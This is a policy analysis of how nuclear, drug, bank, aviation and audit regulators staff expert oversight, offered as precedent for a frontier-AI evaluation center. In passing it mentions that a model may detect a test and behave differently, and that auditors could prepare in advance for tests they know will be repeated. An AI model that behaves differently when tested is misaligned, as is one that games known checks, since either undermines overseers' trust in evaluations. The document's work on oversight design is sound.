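Like the center, nuclear, drug and bank regulators check companies that know more than they do. They all had to find enough specialists, and did so in different ways. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) set up a research office and stationed inspectors at power plants. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) used money from drug companies to hire reviewers. Bank supervisors pay examiners more than ordinary federal salaries and keep teams of them at the largest banks. These arrangements took years to build, and since 2025 all three kinds of regulator have lost staff or announced cuts.

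### Why Congress broke up the Atomic Energy Commission

In 1954 Congress told the Atomic Energy Commission to both regulate and encourage nuclear power, as NRC's *Office of Nuclear Regulatory Research* (2010) recounts. These duties came into serious conflict in the late 1960s, when utilities were ordering much larger reactors. If a big pipe broke and the cooling water escaped, the fuel could melt. Experts had trusted the containment building to hold the radiation in, but in October 1967 a task force reported that a meltdown might breach it. Safety then depended on the emergency cooling system, which floods the core with water, and there was very little experimental evidence that it would work.

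According to the NRC's official history, the Atomic Energy Commission had planned a test reactor in Idaho to get that evidence, but it diverted money from this and other safety research to the fast breeder reactor, a new design it was promoting. In small preliminary tests in late 1970 and early 1971, about 90% of the emergency water flowed out through the broken pipe without reaching the core.

The model core was only 9 inches long, compared with 144 inches in a power reactor, so the tests did not prove that real cooling systems would fail. But the commission tried to keep the tests secret, even from the congressional committee that oversaw its work, partly because the news could have weakened support for the breeder reactor. When they became public, the commission had to hold hearings that lasted 135 days. The final rule made only small changes to the interim one, but the commission had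 lost much of its credibility.

The commission's regulatory staff took the test results seriously and often imposed requirements that the industry opposed. The commission's other mission did harm mainly through the research budget and secrecy. Testers at the Commerce Department's center could likewise do honest work and still lack the money to follow up a worrying result or permission to publish it.

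Congress abolished the commission in October 1974 and gave its regulatory work to the NRC. Safety was one reason, but President Nixon had also asked for an agency that could license plants faster during the energy crisis. The *Energy Reorganization Act of 1974* (U.S. Congress, 1974) gave the NRC five commissioners with five-year terms, no more than three of them from one party. The president could remove a commissioner for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance.

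### A research office that could call on the laboratories

The act also created a research office inside the NRC, so that officials promoting a new reactor could no longer take money from safety research. The office could do its own studies or pay others to do them. Every other federal agency had to provide the research services the NRC requested, at the NRC's expense, and give NRC staff information and physical access to facilities. This let the NRC use the national laboratories without owning them.

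The center has to arrange such help through agreements with other agencies. H.R. 9363 would require its director to consult some of them, but that is a weaker duty than the one in the 1974 act. If the center needed a cleared weapons scientist for three weeks, a law like the 1974 act would require the scientist's laboratory to cooperate. The center would still need money for the work and someone on staff who could tell whether the laboratory had answered the right question.

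Company directors and responsible officers also had a new duty to notify the NRC immediately if they learned of a defect that could create a substantial safety hazard. Anyone who knowingly failed to do so faced a civil penalty. Firms had to post the rule prominently on their premises for workers to read.

### Inspectors who stay at the plant

In the early 1970s, inspectors traveled to nuclear plants from five regional offices. They spent about a quarter of their time on site and the rest preparing and evaluating their inspections, according to GAO's *Placing Resident Inspectors at Nuclear Powerplant Sites* (1979). In June 1974 the government began a two-year trial in which two inspectors lived near the four reactor sites they covered.

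According to *Report to Congress on the Resident Inspector Program* (Greher, Thompson and Slider, 1980), the inspectors in the trial spent more time on site and knew the plants better. There was no clear evidence that they had lost their objectivity, although two people could hardly have settled that question. The NRC then compared four plans, the most expensive of which included watching the control room 24 hours a day. It chose to put at least one full-time inspector at each site, which would more than double inspectors' time on site and cost 30% more than the existing program. Round-the-clock coverage would have cost much more without making the inspectors proportionally more useful.

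The program was still small on March 28, 1979, when a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania and the operators misread what was happening. About half of the reactor's core melted. That July the commissioners approved a minimum of two inspectors at most sites. Congress had provided money for 146 more positions, and the program grew quickly:

| Date | Resident inspectors |
|---|---|
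| 1974 to 1976 (trial) | 2 |
| 1978 | 20 |
| September 1979 | 40, against a goal of 49 |
| November 1979 | 57 |
| September 1980 | 157 planned |
| December 2022 | About 150 |

The 1978 figure comes from the Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC's First-line Nuclear Defenders*, which adds that every operating plant site had a resident inspector by 1981, seven years after the first trial. The NRC filled the early posts largely with its own experienced inspectors, which left the regional offices short of them. Some inspectors lost money when they had to sell one house and buy another.

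Today's resident inspectors include former Navy nuclear staff, people from the industry and recent graduates, according to the NRC. They must pass an examination before a board of at least three people. Specialists from the regional offices help them because no one inspector knows enough about welding, radiation and security to inspect a whole plant.

Resident inspectors can move around the plant without an escort, fetch documents themselves and talk to whoever they need. In the program's first full year, residents spent at least half of their time inspecting, about twice the share for inspectors based in regional offices. Plant owners liked the program because they could discuss technical problems with someone who understood the plant. But the owners would not say that residents made the plant safer, and Greher and colleagues thought it was too early for a firm judgment.

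A House committee had worried that inspectors who saw the same people every day would become too friendly with them. The NRC responded by limiting how long inspectors could stay at one plant, now seven years at most. It also discourages them from attending social events with plant employees and requires them to disclose any earlier relationships. Having two inspectors at a plant helps too, because each can notice if the other is lenient with the owners. Plant owners cannot dismiss a resident inspector, but the embedded evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to admit will work on the companies' terms.

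Even a permanent presence left gaps. GAO's *Better Inspection Management Would Improve Oversight of Operating Nuclear Plants* (1985) was still examining how the NRC had responded to the accident's lessons. In 1996 the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group critical of the NRC, counted 389 important safety improvements that plant operators said they had made but the NRC had not verified. The NRC had inspectors at all of these plants, but inspectors can check only what they are assigned time to check.

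Before the Three Mile Island accident, similar malfunctions had occurred at other plants, but nobody had put the reports together and warned the operators. The NRC responded by creating an office to review operating data from every plant. It also tightened operator training and paid more attention to small failures, having previously concentrated on the sudden break of a large pipe.

### The NRC since 2025

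Since 1990, Congress has required the NRC to recover most of its budget through fees on the companies it regulates. The fees give the agency a steady source of funds, but the money goes to the Treasury, and Congress still decides each year how much the NRC may spend.

A May 2025 executive order linked the NRC's fees to how quickly it makes decisions. The order requires the NRC to decide on new reactors within 18 months and on license renewals within 12. POWER's *NRC Launches Major Reorganization as Licensing Deadlines and Reform Workload Intensify* (2026) reports that limits on fee recovery enforce these deadlines. If a reviewer finds a problem in the seventeenth month of a new reactor review, asking for more time could therefore cost the agency money.

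In June 2025 President Trump fired Christopher Hanson, a Democratic commissioner and former chair. Kaufman (2025), in *Resignation of a top US nuclear regulator seen as an attack*, reported that critics considered the firing illegal. Annie Caputo, a Republican commissioner, announced her resignation the next month. She said she wanted to focus on her family, but an industry consultant attributed her departure to pressure on the commission's independence.

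The NRC's staff fell from 2,957 in July 2024 to 2,477 in June 2026, according to a GAO report quoted in Freedom Bunker's *The NRC Lost A Sixth Of Its Staff* (2026), an opinion piece that defends the changes. The NRC dismissed only four people, and nine in ten of those who left had retired or resigned, but many were senior. Commissioner Bradley Crowell told senators in May 2026 that the agency had lost 510 employees in 16 months and hired 59, according to FedScoop's *NRC efficiency plan to reuse DOE, DOD data met with skepticism*. He also told them that interns and fellows would replace the agency's most experienced people.

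A third of the NRC's staff could already retire, and hiring replacements is slow. An inspector general found that hiring at the agency takes eight steps and an average of 148 days, according to FEDweek's *Federal Manager's Daily Report*. Hiring takes this long even though the NRC is outside the ordinary competitive civil service, as some of the positions IFP recommends for the center would be.

The NRC has nevertheless worked faster. It approved construction of a new type of small reactor in 14 months, compared with an earlier estimate of 36. Sen. Shelley Moore Capito, a West Virginia Republican, said the agency had also completed its fastest second renewal of a reactor license, in roughly half the usual time and at half the usual cost (EIN Presswire, *Chairman Capito Opening Statement at Hearing to Examine Proposed NRC FY2027 Budget*). These results suggest that some of the old process was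 unnecessary. Crowell cautioned that the NRC has been able to review applications roughly one at a time, and that handling several at once would be a harder test (EIN Presswire, *Chairman Capito Asks NRC Commissioners About ADVANCE Act Implementation and Increased Efficiency*). GAO considered it too soon to tell whether the new methods had made up for the lost staff.

Inspections may be a greater concern than licensing, because a missed defect can stay hidden for years. *Trump has undermined the agency tasked with making sure America never has* (Nilsen, March 2026) reported on an internal proposal to cut annual inspection hours by 40%. Officials said the cuts would not affect resident inspectors. An NRC employee told Nilsen that government inspectors "have found stuff the plants did not find," including some significant safety problems.

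In October the NRC finalized a rule that lets companies support a license application with test data from the Energy and Defense Departments. FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD* reports that the NRC promised to keep reviewing each application independently. Reusing good data saves time, but reviewers have to know enough to notice when a test does not apply to the new reactor. GAO (2026) still lists having enough knowledgeable reviewers among the NRC's priorities.

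### How the FDA checks drugs it did not test

The FDA got its main powers after two disasters. In 1937 a medicine called Elixir Sulfanilamide killed more than 100 people, and the next year Congress required companies to show that a new drug was safe before selling it. In the early 1960s thalidomide caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies, mostly in Europe. An FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, had kept it off the American market by repeatedly asking the manufacturer for better evidence. Congress responded to the thalidomide disaster in 1962 by requiring proof that drugs are effective as well as safe.

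The FDA rarely repeats a company's clinical trials, because doing so would take years, cost a great deal and expose more patients to an unproven drug. The company pays for the trials and submits the results, usually including data on individual patients. FDA doctors, chemists, pharmacologists and statisticians then examine how the company designed the trials and often run their own analyses of the data. A statistician might find, for example, that a drug looks effective only because the company excluded patients who dropped out early.

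Inspectors check that the data are real by visiting some of the clinics that ran the trials and comparing patients' medical records with what the company submitted. Other inspectors visit the factories, and a company that refuses an inspection can lose the right to sell drugs made there.

The FDA also gets involved long before a drug goes on sale. A company must file its plans before it first tests a new drug in people, and the agency has 30 days to object. A comparable rule for AI would apply to risky internal tests, including tests of models that the developer never intends to release, such as the prototype behind the Hugging Face incident.

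### What user fees bought

By the late 1980s, drug companies and patients, especially people with AIDS, were complaining that the FDA took too long to review drugs. The agency needed more reviewers, but Congress did not want to pay for them all. In 1992 Congress passed the Prescription Drug User Fee Act, which charged companies for applications, products and factories. The fee for a full application began at $100,000 and is now more than $4 million. In return, the FDA agreed to meet deadlines for reviewing most applications.

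In a 2002 review of the program, GAO found that the fees had let the FDA increase its drug review staff by 77% in eight years. The median time to approve a standard new drug fell from about 27 months in 1993 to about 14 months in 2001. The larger staff is the most obvious explanation, though better applications and management may also have helped.

By law, the FDA can collect and spend fees from drug companies only if Congress keeps its own funding for the agency above a minimum, so lawmakers cannot simply replace public money with company money. Even so, fees now pay for roughly two-thirds of the FDA's work on human drugs.

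Critics argue that the fees drug companies pay make the FDA too eager to please the industry. The fee program expires every five years, and before each renewal the FDA negotiates its performance goals with the companies, which can ask for faster reviews and more meetings. They cannot buy an approval, because they pay the fee whatever the FDA decides. For its first ten years, the program also barred the FDA from spending the fees on monitoring the safety of drugs already on sale, which left less money for that work than for approving drugs.

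The evidence on safety is mixed. GAO found that 3.10% of the new drugs the FDA approved in the eight years before the law were later withdrawn for safety reasons, compared with 3.47% of those approved in the eight years after. Withdrawals are so rare that this small difference doesn't show much. In 2008 Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist at Harvard, and colleagues found that drugs approved just before a review deadline were more likely to have serious safety problems later. FDA staff disputed their data. That same year the economist Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated that faster approvals had saved far more years of life than unsafe drugs could have taken.

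The fees therefore seem to have sped up the FDA's reviews without clearly making them less careful. The deadlines are a more plausible source of harm than the money, because a reviewer who still has doubts about a drug near the deadline must choose between approving it and missing the target.

The fees did not fully protect the agency from political decisions. In March 2025 the Department of Health and Human Services announced it would cut about 3,500 FDA jobs. It said the cuts would spare reviewers and inspectors, but both depend on staff who arrange travel, maintain databases and write policy. Richard Pazdur, who had led the FDA's cancer drug reviews for years, became head of its drug center that November and announced his retirement within weeks. The current fee program runs until September 2027, so Congress will soon have to set its terms again.

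### Examiners inside the banks

The federal government has examined national banks since the 1860s. The law lets examiners look into all of a bank's affairs and question its officers under oath. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the Federal Reserve assign full-time teams to the largest banks, and many team members have worked on site. The banks pay for the OCC through regular assessments, and the Federal Reserve covers its costs from its own income, so neither depends on an annual appropriation.

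Bank regulators' pay became a serious problem in the 1980s, when hundreds of savings and loan associations failed and the government needed people who understood complicated finances. A 1989 law let the main bank regulators set salaries outside the General Schedule and required them to keep their pay comparable with one another's. Experienced examiners can now earn well above the General Schedule limit, though still less than senior bankers. That gap is much smaller than the pay cut a researcher would take to move from a frontier developer to the center.

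Examiners also review the mathematical models that banks use to measure risk. An international agreement of 1996 let banks base part of their capital, the shareholders' money that absorbs losses, on their own estimates of how much they might lose in a day of trading. Supervisors needed a way to tell whether those estimates were honest. Suppose a bank reports a daily loss that it expects to exceed on only 1% of trading days. Over 250 trading days, about a year, it should exceed that figure about

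250 × 0.01 = 2.5

times. The rules allowed up to four such days without a penalty. Five or more led to closer questioning and usually a higher capital requirement, and ten or more meant that the model was presumed to be wrong.

This test can still miss a bad model. If losses exceed the bank's figure on 2% of days, twice as often as the bank claims, the model still has about a 44% chance of passing with four or fewer such days in a year. An accurate model has about an 11% chance of failing. Supervisors therefore also have to read the model's assumptions and ask why the bank chose them.

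Bank examiners don't always question a bank's model in time. In January 2012 JPMorgan Chase adopted a new model for one of its trading units, which cut the unit's reported risk by about half. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency had dozens of examiners at the bank and received reports of the change, but did not question the model at the time. The unit later lost more than $6 billion.

### Silicon Valley Bank

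The failure of Silicon Valley Bank in March 2023 shows the same weakness more clearly. The bank had tripled in size between 2019 and 2021, largely on deposits from technology companies. It put much of the money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose. Customers withdrew more than $40 billion on March 9 and were about to withdraw another $100 billion the next day, when regulators closed the bank.

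The Federal Reserve's review of its supervision of Silicon Valley Bank, led by Vice Chair Michael Barr and published in April 2023, concluded that supervisors were slow to recognize how serious the bank's problems were and did not act quickly enough to make the bank fix the problems they found. The bank had 31 open supervisory findings when it failed, about three times as many as similar banks. In 2022 it had also changed the assumptions in its interest rate model in a way that made its risk look smaller. Supervisors started preparing a formal agreement to force improvements that year but had not delivered it by the time the bank failed.

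The examiners had legal access and training, and were paid far better than most federal employees. Barr blamed some of the delay on a change in attitude after 2018, when supervisors felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to collect more evidence before acting. Staffing probably contributed too, because the Federal Reserve's supervision staff shrank by 3% between 2016 and 2022 while bank assets grew by 37%. In a separate 2023 review, GAO also found that supervisors had identified problems but failed to escalate them.

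Bank supervisors have since planned staff cuts. In 2025 the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which insures deposits and supervises many banks, said it would cut about 20% of its staff. That October the Federal Reserve Board said it would cut its supervision staff by about 30% by the end of 2026. The Board's leaders argue that examiners spent too much time on procedures and should concentrate on serious financial risks. This could help if it leads examiners to act sooner on their most important findings, but Silicon Valley Bank's examiners had already found important problems and needed to act on them.

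### What would work for frontier AI

Resident inspectors fit frontier AI well because it has so few developers. The NRC planned to cover 86 sites in 1980, whereas a team of 12 could put two inspectors at each of six AI developers. Under IFP's cost model for the center, 12 people would cost about $5.5 million a year, which is more than half of the center's 2026 appropriation but very little for a regulator. The inspectors would need support from specialists based elsewhere, as the NRC's residents do.

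Resident inspectors would also suit the speed of AI development better than a long review of each model. A drug can wait a year for FDA review, but a frontier developer may release several models in that time. An inspector who knows the developer's systems could follow a new model through training and notice when the company changed its monitoring. The seven-year limit would be far too long for studying one generation of models, but it might be reasonable for learning how a company works. Moving inspectors between developers every two or three years would reduce the risk of their growing too close to a company, but they would take commercial secrets with them and would need strict confidentiality rules.

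The FDA's method of checking company data would also save a small AI regulator a great deal of money. Its testers could examine the developer's transcripts and scoring code and repeat a sample of the runs. But the FDA can demand trials that doctors and statisticians broadly trust, and no evaluation of a frontier model is as widely trusted. Unlike a drug, a model may also detect a test and behave differently. An AI regulator would therefore have to design more of its own tests than the FDA does.

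The NRC's research office is therefore the most important feature to copy from the three regulators. Nuclear regulators in 1971 also lacked settled safety measures, since nobody had tested emergency cooling in a full-sized reactor, and research eventually gave them better ones. For AI, preventing other officials from diverting the research budget would matter as much as the budget's size, and the researchers would need to be able to send unwelcome results to Congress.

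The bank supervisors' daily check on risk models is much harder to copy. A bank finds out every trading day whether its losses exceeded its estimate. AI developers have no such record for catastrophes, and it would be unacceptable to wait for one. Nuclear regulators had the same problem in 1975, when a study led by the engineer Norman Rasmussen estimated that the risks of reactor accidents were very small. Critics said the study had missed many of the ways an accident could happen. The NRC withdrew its full endorsement of the study's summary in January 1979, two months before the Three Mile Island accident.

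AI developers have had a growing number of smaller incidents. Requiring every company to report them to one office, which would compare the reports, could help regulators notice a pattern before a disaster. The 1974 nuclear law puts the duty to report on directors and responsible officers, so it would need some changes to work for AI. Some OpenAI staff noticed warning signs before the Hugging Face attack, but the leaders responsible did not understand the problem until weeks later. An AI reporting rule should therefore cover the staff who run the tests and make sure they can report directly to the government.

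User fees could easily pay for all this. If six developers split the $84 million a year that IFP estimates for an equipped center, each would pay $14 million, which is very little for companies of their size. But each would also be funding a sixth of its regulator's budget, which could give it influence over the center. Congress could reduce that risk by setting the fees in law and keeping developers out of negotiations over deadlines. It could also require a minimum level of public funding, as it does for the FDA, and let the center match bank regulators' pay scales to attract specialists.

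None of this would help if inspectors found a serious problem and the regulator then spent a year deciding what to do. Congress could require the regulator to set a deadline for fixing each serious problem and to publish its reason for any extension. If a developer missed the deadline, the regulator would have to take the next step, such as restricting the model's use, unless a named official decided otherwise and explained the delay at the time, rather than after an accident.

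## What happened when regulators relied on company engineers and private auditors

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets manufacturers' engineers make many of its safety findings. US law leaves most checking of company accounts to private accounting firms, which are paid by the companies they audit. These are the closest precedents for having developers or licensed auditors check frontier models. Delegated checking missed a dangerous flaw in the Boeing 737 MAX, and two of the planes crashed, killing 346 people. Paid auditors approved false accounts at the energy company Enron. Congress later changed both systems, so there is some evidence about which reforms work.

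### How the FAA delegates its work

Before airlines can fly a new airliner, the FAA has to issue a type certificate, which approves the design. Since 1958 the law has let the agency delegate parts of this job to qualified people outside government, including the manufacturer's employees. The Special Committee to review the Federal Aviation Administration's Aircraft Certification Process (2020), a panel of five experts that the Secretary of Transportation appointed after the crashes, describes the system in its *Official Report of the Special Committee*. For the 737 MAX, the main steps were:

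1. The FAA authorized Boeing to run a unit of employees who would act for the agency. Boeing chose the members, following a manual that the FAA had approved.
2. Boeing applied for a certificate, and the two sides divided the project into certification plans for different parts of the design.
3. The FAA judged the risk of each plan and decided whether to keep it or delegate it.
4. On delegated plans, members of Boeing's unit reviewed the design, witnessed tests and decided whether it met the rules.
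5. The FAA reviewed the unit's work and issued the certificate.

Company employees are not allowed to approve unproven technologies, exemptions or the special conditions that the FAA sets for unusual designs. An FAA team audits the company's unit in detail every two years.

Boeing's unit had 1,399 members when the committee reported. The FAA office that oversaw Boeing had 47 employees, according to World of Aviation, or about one for every 30 members. Specialists elsewhere in the FAA helped, but the agency's whole aircraft certification staff was about 1,340.

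The FAA delegated more of the certification work to Boeing as the project went on, from 28 of 87 tasks in 2013 to 79 of 91 (87%) by November 2016, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). The Special Committee puts the starting figure at 35 of 93 plans. These counts don't prove that the FAA delegated too much, because it normally hands over more work as it grows more confident in a design, and some plans matter far more than others.

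### The flight-control software on the 737 MAX

Boeing developed the 737 MAX to compete with a new Airbus model. The MAX's larger engines and their position on the wing made it less stable in some conditions, so Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). If a sensor showed the nose pointing too high, MCAS moved a surface on the tail to push the nose down. The plane had two such sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time. A false reading could therefore make MCAS push the nose down in normal flight, and do so again after the pilots corrected it.

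Boeing could certify the 737 MAX by amending the 737's existing type certificate, which dated from 1967, so the FAA concentrated on what had changed. Boeing listed 12 significant changes, and MCAS came under the eleventh, "system revisions." All the experts the Special Committee interviewed thought a new certificate would not have made the plane safer, but the committee still wanted the FAA to look harder at the way many small changes work together. Frontier developers could use a similar route if a law let them submit a new model as an update to an old one.

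House investigators found that Boeing knew several things the FAA did not. In 2012 a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake, and considered the result "catastrophic." Federal guidelines assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds. Four FAA representatives at Boeing knew about the test, but the investigators found no evidence that any of them had told the agency.

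In June 2013 Boeing employees decided to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system, because calling it new might lead to more certification work and pilot training. One of the FAA's representatives at the company agreed. Another asked in 2015 whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. In 2016 a representative raised concerns about repeated activation but did not pass them on to the FAA.

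In March 2016 Boeing's managers approved a redesign that let MCAS act at low speed and move the tail surface about four times as far. Within hours, Boeing asked the FAA to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The FAA officials who agreed to the removal did not learn about the redesign until after the first crash. House investigators could not tell whether Boeing had coordinated the two decisions.

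On October 29, 2018, a faulty sensor on a Lion Air flight in Indonesia made MCAS push the nose down more than 20 times before the plane crashed. The pilots on the plane's previous flight had saved it by switching off power to the tail surface, but had not recorded this in the maintenance log. An Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed in much the same way the following March.

The House report came from the committee's Democratic staff, and Republicans called it "partisan," according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. But the Transportation Department's inspector general agreed on the central point, concluding in *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight* (February 2021) that the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first accident. A Senate Commerce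 Committee investigation under a Republican chairman found that Boeing had improperly influenced FAA simulator tests of pilots' reactions while the agency was deciding whether to let the plane fly again.

### What the FAA's engineers could have found

The FAA knew that MCAS existed. According to the Special Committee, the agency kept control of the flight-control design for several years before delegating it, and FAA pilots flew the plane with MCAS working normally and with it inoperative. Neither condition reproduced what happened in the crashes, when MCAS worked as Boeing designed it but acted on a false reading.

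An experienced engineer who had studied the full design could have asked what would happen if the sensor failed. Even without Boeing's 2012 result, the FAA could also have put ordinary airline pilots in a simulator, triggered MCAS without warning and timed their responses. Instead, Boeing and the FAA both assumed that pilots would recognize the problem as a fault they already knew how to handle, and the FAA's rules did not require tests that combined a mechanical failure with human error.

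The FAA would still have needed to know about the 2016 redesign to run the right test. This was harder because the FAA office that reviewed the flight controls and the one that dealt with pilot training did not share enough information. The inspector general also found that engineers in the FAA's Boeing office struggled to do certification work while supervising Boeing's unit.

More engineers would not have helped where managers overruled them. The House report describes two such cases, involving rudder cables on Boeing's 737 MAX and lightning protection on its 787. After the Lion Air crash, an FAA analysis estimated that without a software fix, the 737 MAX could have about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. The agency let the plane keep flying while Boeing worked on the fix.

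Members of Boeing's unit also faced pressure from their employer. In a 2016 company survey, 39% of respondents reported "undue pressure." The FAA already knew about this conflict of interest. Under a settlement that took effect that January, it had barred the unit's two top managers from advocating for Boeing. The company paid $12 million and risked another $24 million if it broke the agreement. Both sums were small next to its gross profits of more than $80 billion between 2010 and 2015.

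### The 2020 reform law and delegation since then

In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. The law kept delegation but gave the FAA a say over each new member of a company's unit and required the agency to assign advisers to them. It also set fines for interfering with a unit member's work. Manufacturers now have to tell the FAA about safety-critical systems, including software that can change a plane's flight path without the pilot's command. Before delegating a critical design feature, the FAA has to check the manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will react.

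These changes address much of what went wrong with MCAS, but the law could not remove Boeing's power over its employees. An expert panel created by the law reported in February 2024 that Boeing had made its unit more independent, but that managers could still retaliate against members through pay and furlough rankings. In September 2025 the FAA proposed fining Boeing about $3.1 million for several violations. According to the agency, a Boeing employee had pressed a unit member to approve a 737 MAX that did not meet standards so that the company could deliver it on schedule.

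The FAA has also taken back some delegated work and then returned it. In 2019 it stopped letting Boeing issue the final airworthiness certificate for each new 737 MAX, and in 2022 it did the same for the 787. In September 2025 it let Boeing resume the work in alternate weeks, which allows inspectors to compare Boeing's decisions with their own. An AI regulator could similarly have its staff repeat every second audit for a time. By June 2026 the FAA had closed 12 of the 14 recommendations the inspector general made in 2021. One of the two that remained open covers how the FAA reviews new technology that a manufacturer adds to an old design.

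### The case for delegation

The Special Committee warned against dismantling the delegation system. It argued mainly that a regulator's staff gradually lose touch with the newest technology, while company engineers work with it every day. Delegating routine work also gives FAA engineers more time for unusual or dangerous features. Canada and Europe delegate some certification work too. In October 2018, weeks before the Lion Air crash, Congress told the FAA to use delegation more fully.

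Replacing Boeing's 1,399 unit members with an equal number of government employees would roughly double the FAA's certification staff. If each employee cost $200,000 a year, the total would be about $280 million annually. The FAA had about 7,500 designees in all, though many did this work only part-time.

The safety record also supports delegation. Deaths on US airlines fell from 80.9 per 100 million passengers in fiscal 1996 to 0.6 in fiscal 2019. This comparison exaggerates the long-term improvement because several major crashes made 1996 unusually deadly, and it excludes the two 737 MAX crashes, which involved foreign airlines. Better training and air traffic control also contributed to the improvement. Still, flying became extremely safe while the FAA was delegating more, so delegation can work when the rules are well established and millions of flights a year expose mistakes, two conditions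 that frontier AI does not yet meet.

### Why Enron's auditor approved its accounts

Enron hid debts and losses in partnerships, some of them run by its own chief financial officer. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, was one of the world's five largest accounting firms. In 2000 Enron paid Andersen about $25 million for its audit and $27 million for other services, including consulting. Andersen could therefore have lost more than $50 million a year if it had refused to approve Enron's accounts.

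Andersen had people who understood the accounting. Carl Bass, a specialist who advised the firm's audit teams on difficult questions, objected to some of Enron's methods. Enron complained, and Andersen removed him from its Enron work in March 2001. Enron filed for bankruptcy that December. Enron had withheld important facts from Andersen, but the firm knew enough to ask harder questions.

At that time, the large accounting firms checked one another's work. Deloitte reviewed Andersen and gave it a favorable report around the time Enron collapsed. No government body regularly inspected completed audits, although the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock market, could investigate suspected fraud.

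Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in July 2002, soon after another Andersen client, the telephone company WorldCom, admitted to a huge accounting fraud. The act barred auditors from selling most kinds of consulting to the companies they audit and required the lead partner on an audit to change every five years. It also made independent directors responsible for hiring the auditor, instead of the executives whose figures the auditor would check. The act reduced the conflict of interest but didn't end it, because the audited company still pays the auditor.

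### How the audit board inspects auditors

The act also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a nonprofit corporation (PCAOB, 2025). It sets auditing standards, registers and inspects firms, and can fine them or bar them from auditing public companies. The SEC appoints its members and approves its budget. The board inspects firms with more than 100 public-company clients every year and smaller firms every three years, according to Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary Inspection Results Show Improvement for Large Audit Firms This Year* (2025).

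The board's inspectors choose some of a firm's audits, often those with a higher risk of error. They read the auditors' working papers and question the team, but do not repeat the whole audit. They then judge whether the auditors had enough evidence for their opinion. If not, the inspectors list this as a serious finding in Part I.A of the published report, although the company's accounts may still be correct.

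Thomson Reuters' *Audit Deficiency Rate Drops in 2024 in Sign of Improvement* (2025) and PCAOB's *Staff Update on 2024 Inspection Activities* (2025) give the share of inspected audits with deficiencies. Clients of the Big Four audit firms (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC) make up about 80% of the US stock market by value.

| Inspection year | All inspected firms | Big Four |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 29% | 12% |
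| 2021 | 34% | 16% |
| 2022 | 40% | 26% |
| 2023 | 46% | 26% |
| 2024 | 39% | 20% |

The rates are probably lower across all audits, since inspectors look for risky ones. The Center for Audit Quality's *PCAOB Inspection Reports* (2026), which gives the audit industry's view, also cautions that inspections are not a full assessment of a firm. Still, the problem occurs among licensed professionals who work under detailed standards and know that an inspector may later read their files. AI auditors would start with much weaker standards, so a license alone would be weak evidence of the quality of their work.

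The Big Four's rate fell to 8% in 2025, according to Flook's *Big Four Firms Show Significant Improvement in PCAOB Audit Inspection Results* (2026). The firms may have improved, or the inspectors may have become less strict. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be* (2026) put the odds of such a drop happening by chance at 1 in 14,000 and expressed doubt that better audits explained it. Accounting Today's *PCAOB inspection reports of largest audit firms show improvements* noted that the results came from "a mostly reconstituted board and inspection program." The same inspectors found serious problems in about a third of the audits they examined at two smaller firms, BDO and Grant Thornton, so they had not become lenient with everyone. They also found fault with 66% of the brokerage audits they inspected, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Majority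 of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026).

A regulator could prepare for this kind of dispute by keeping part of its inspection method the same from year to year. It could also have a second team recheck some audits without seeing the first team's findings. If the second team found many more problems, the regulator would know that its inspectors had changed.

Audit firms can also compromise the inspectors who check their work. From 2015 to 2017, KPMG obtained confidential lists of the audits that the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board planned to inspect, partly by hiring a member of the board's staff. KPMG employees used the lists to review and improve their files before the inspectors arrived. The SEC fined the firm $50 million in 2019. An AI auditor that knew which tests the government planned to repeat could likewise improve its files on those tests beforehand.

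### Attempts to abolish or shrink the board

The board expects to have 817 employees by the end of 2026, 47 fewer than at the start of the year, according to Accounting Today's *PCAOB to tighten budget in 2026*. Its 2026 budget is $362.1 million, about 36 times the center's appropriation but 9.4% less than in 2025. Most of the money comes from fees on public companies and brokerages, so accounting firms do not directly fund their inspector. The SEC cut those fees by 18.4%, to $306 million. It also cut the chair's pay by 52% and the other board members' pay by 42%, CFO Dive reported. SEC Chair Paul Atkins said the fee "functions as a tax," according to King & Spalding's *SEC Approves 2026 PCAOB Budget* (2026).

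In 2025 House Republicans tried to use a large tax and spending bill to abolish the board and move its work to the SEC. The Senate parliamentarian ruled that the provision did not belong in that kind of bill, and Congress left it out of the final law. The board's chair, Erica Williams, resigned that July at Atkins's request.

The SEC might have struggled to take over audit inspections. Its staff had shrunk by 15% since early 2025, and some divisions, including the office of its chief accountant, had lost 40%, according to Thomson Reuters' *PCAOB Slashes 2026 Budget, Board Member Salaries in Historic Move*. Moving inspections to a larger agency can save on administration, but that agency would need to keep the people who know how to inspect an audit.

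### What more expert staff could have prevented

Expert supervisors would have made a large difference to some of these failures and very little to others:

| Type of failure | 737 MAX | Company audits | Would more expert staff in government have helped? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expertise | The FAA did not work out how the software, the sensor and the pilots would affect one another | Many inspected auditors lacked enough evidence for their opinions | Yes, if they had time to examine the work closely |
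| Incentive | Boeing controlled the pay and careers of the FAA's representatives | Andersen earned more than $50 million a year from Enron | Partly, by making careless approval easier to catch |
| Disclosure | Boeing did not tell the FAA about slow pilot reactions | Enron hid losses in partnerships | Partly, because experts know what to ask for |
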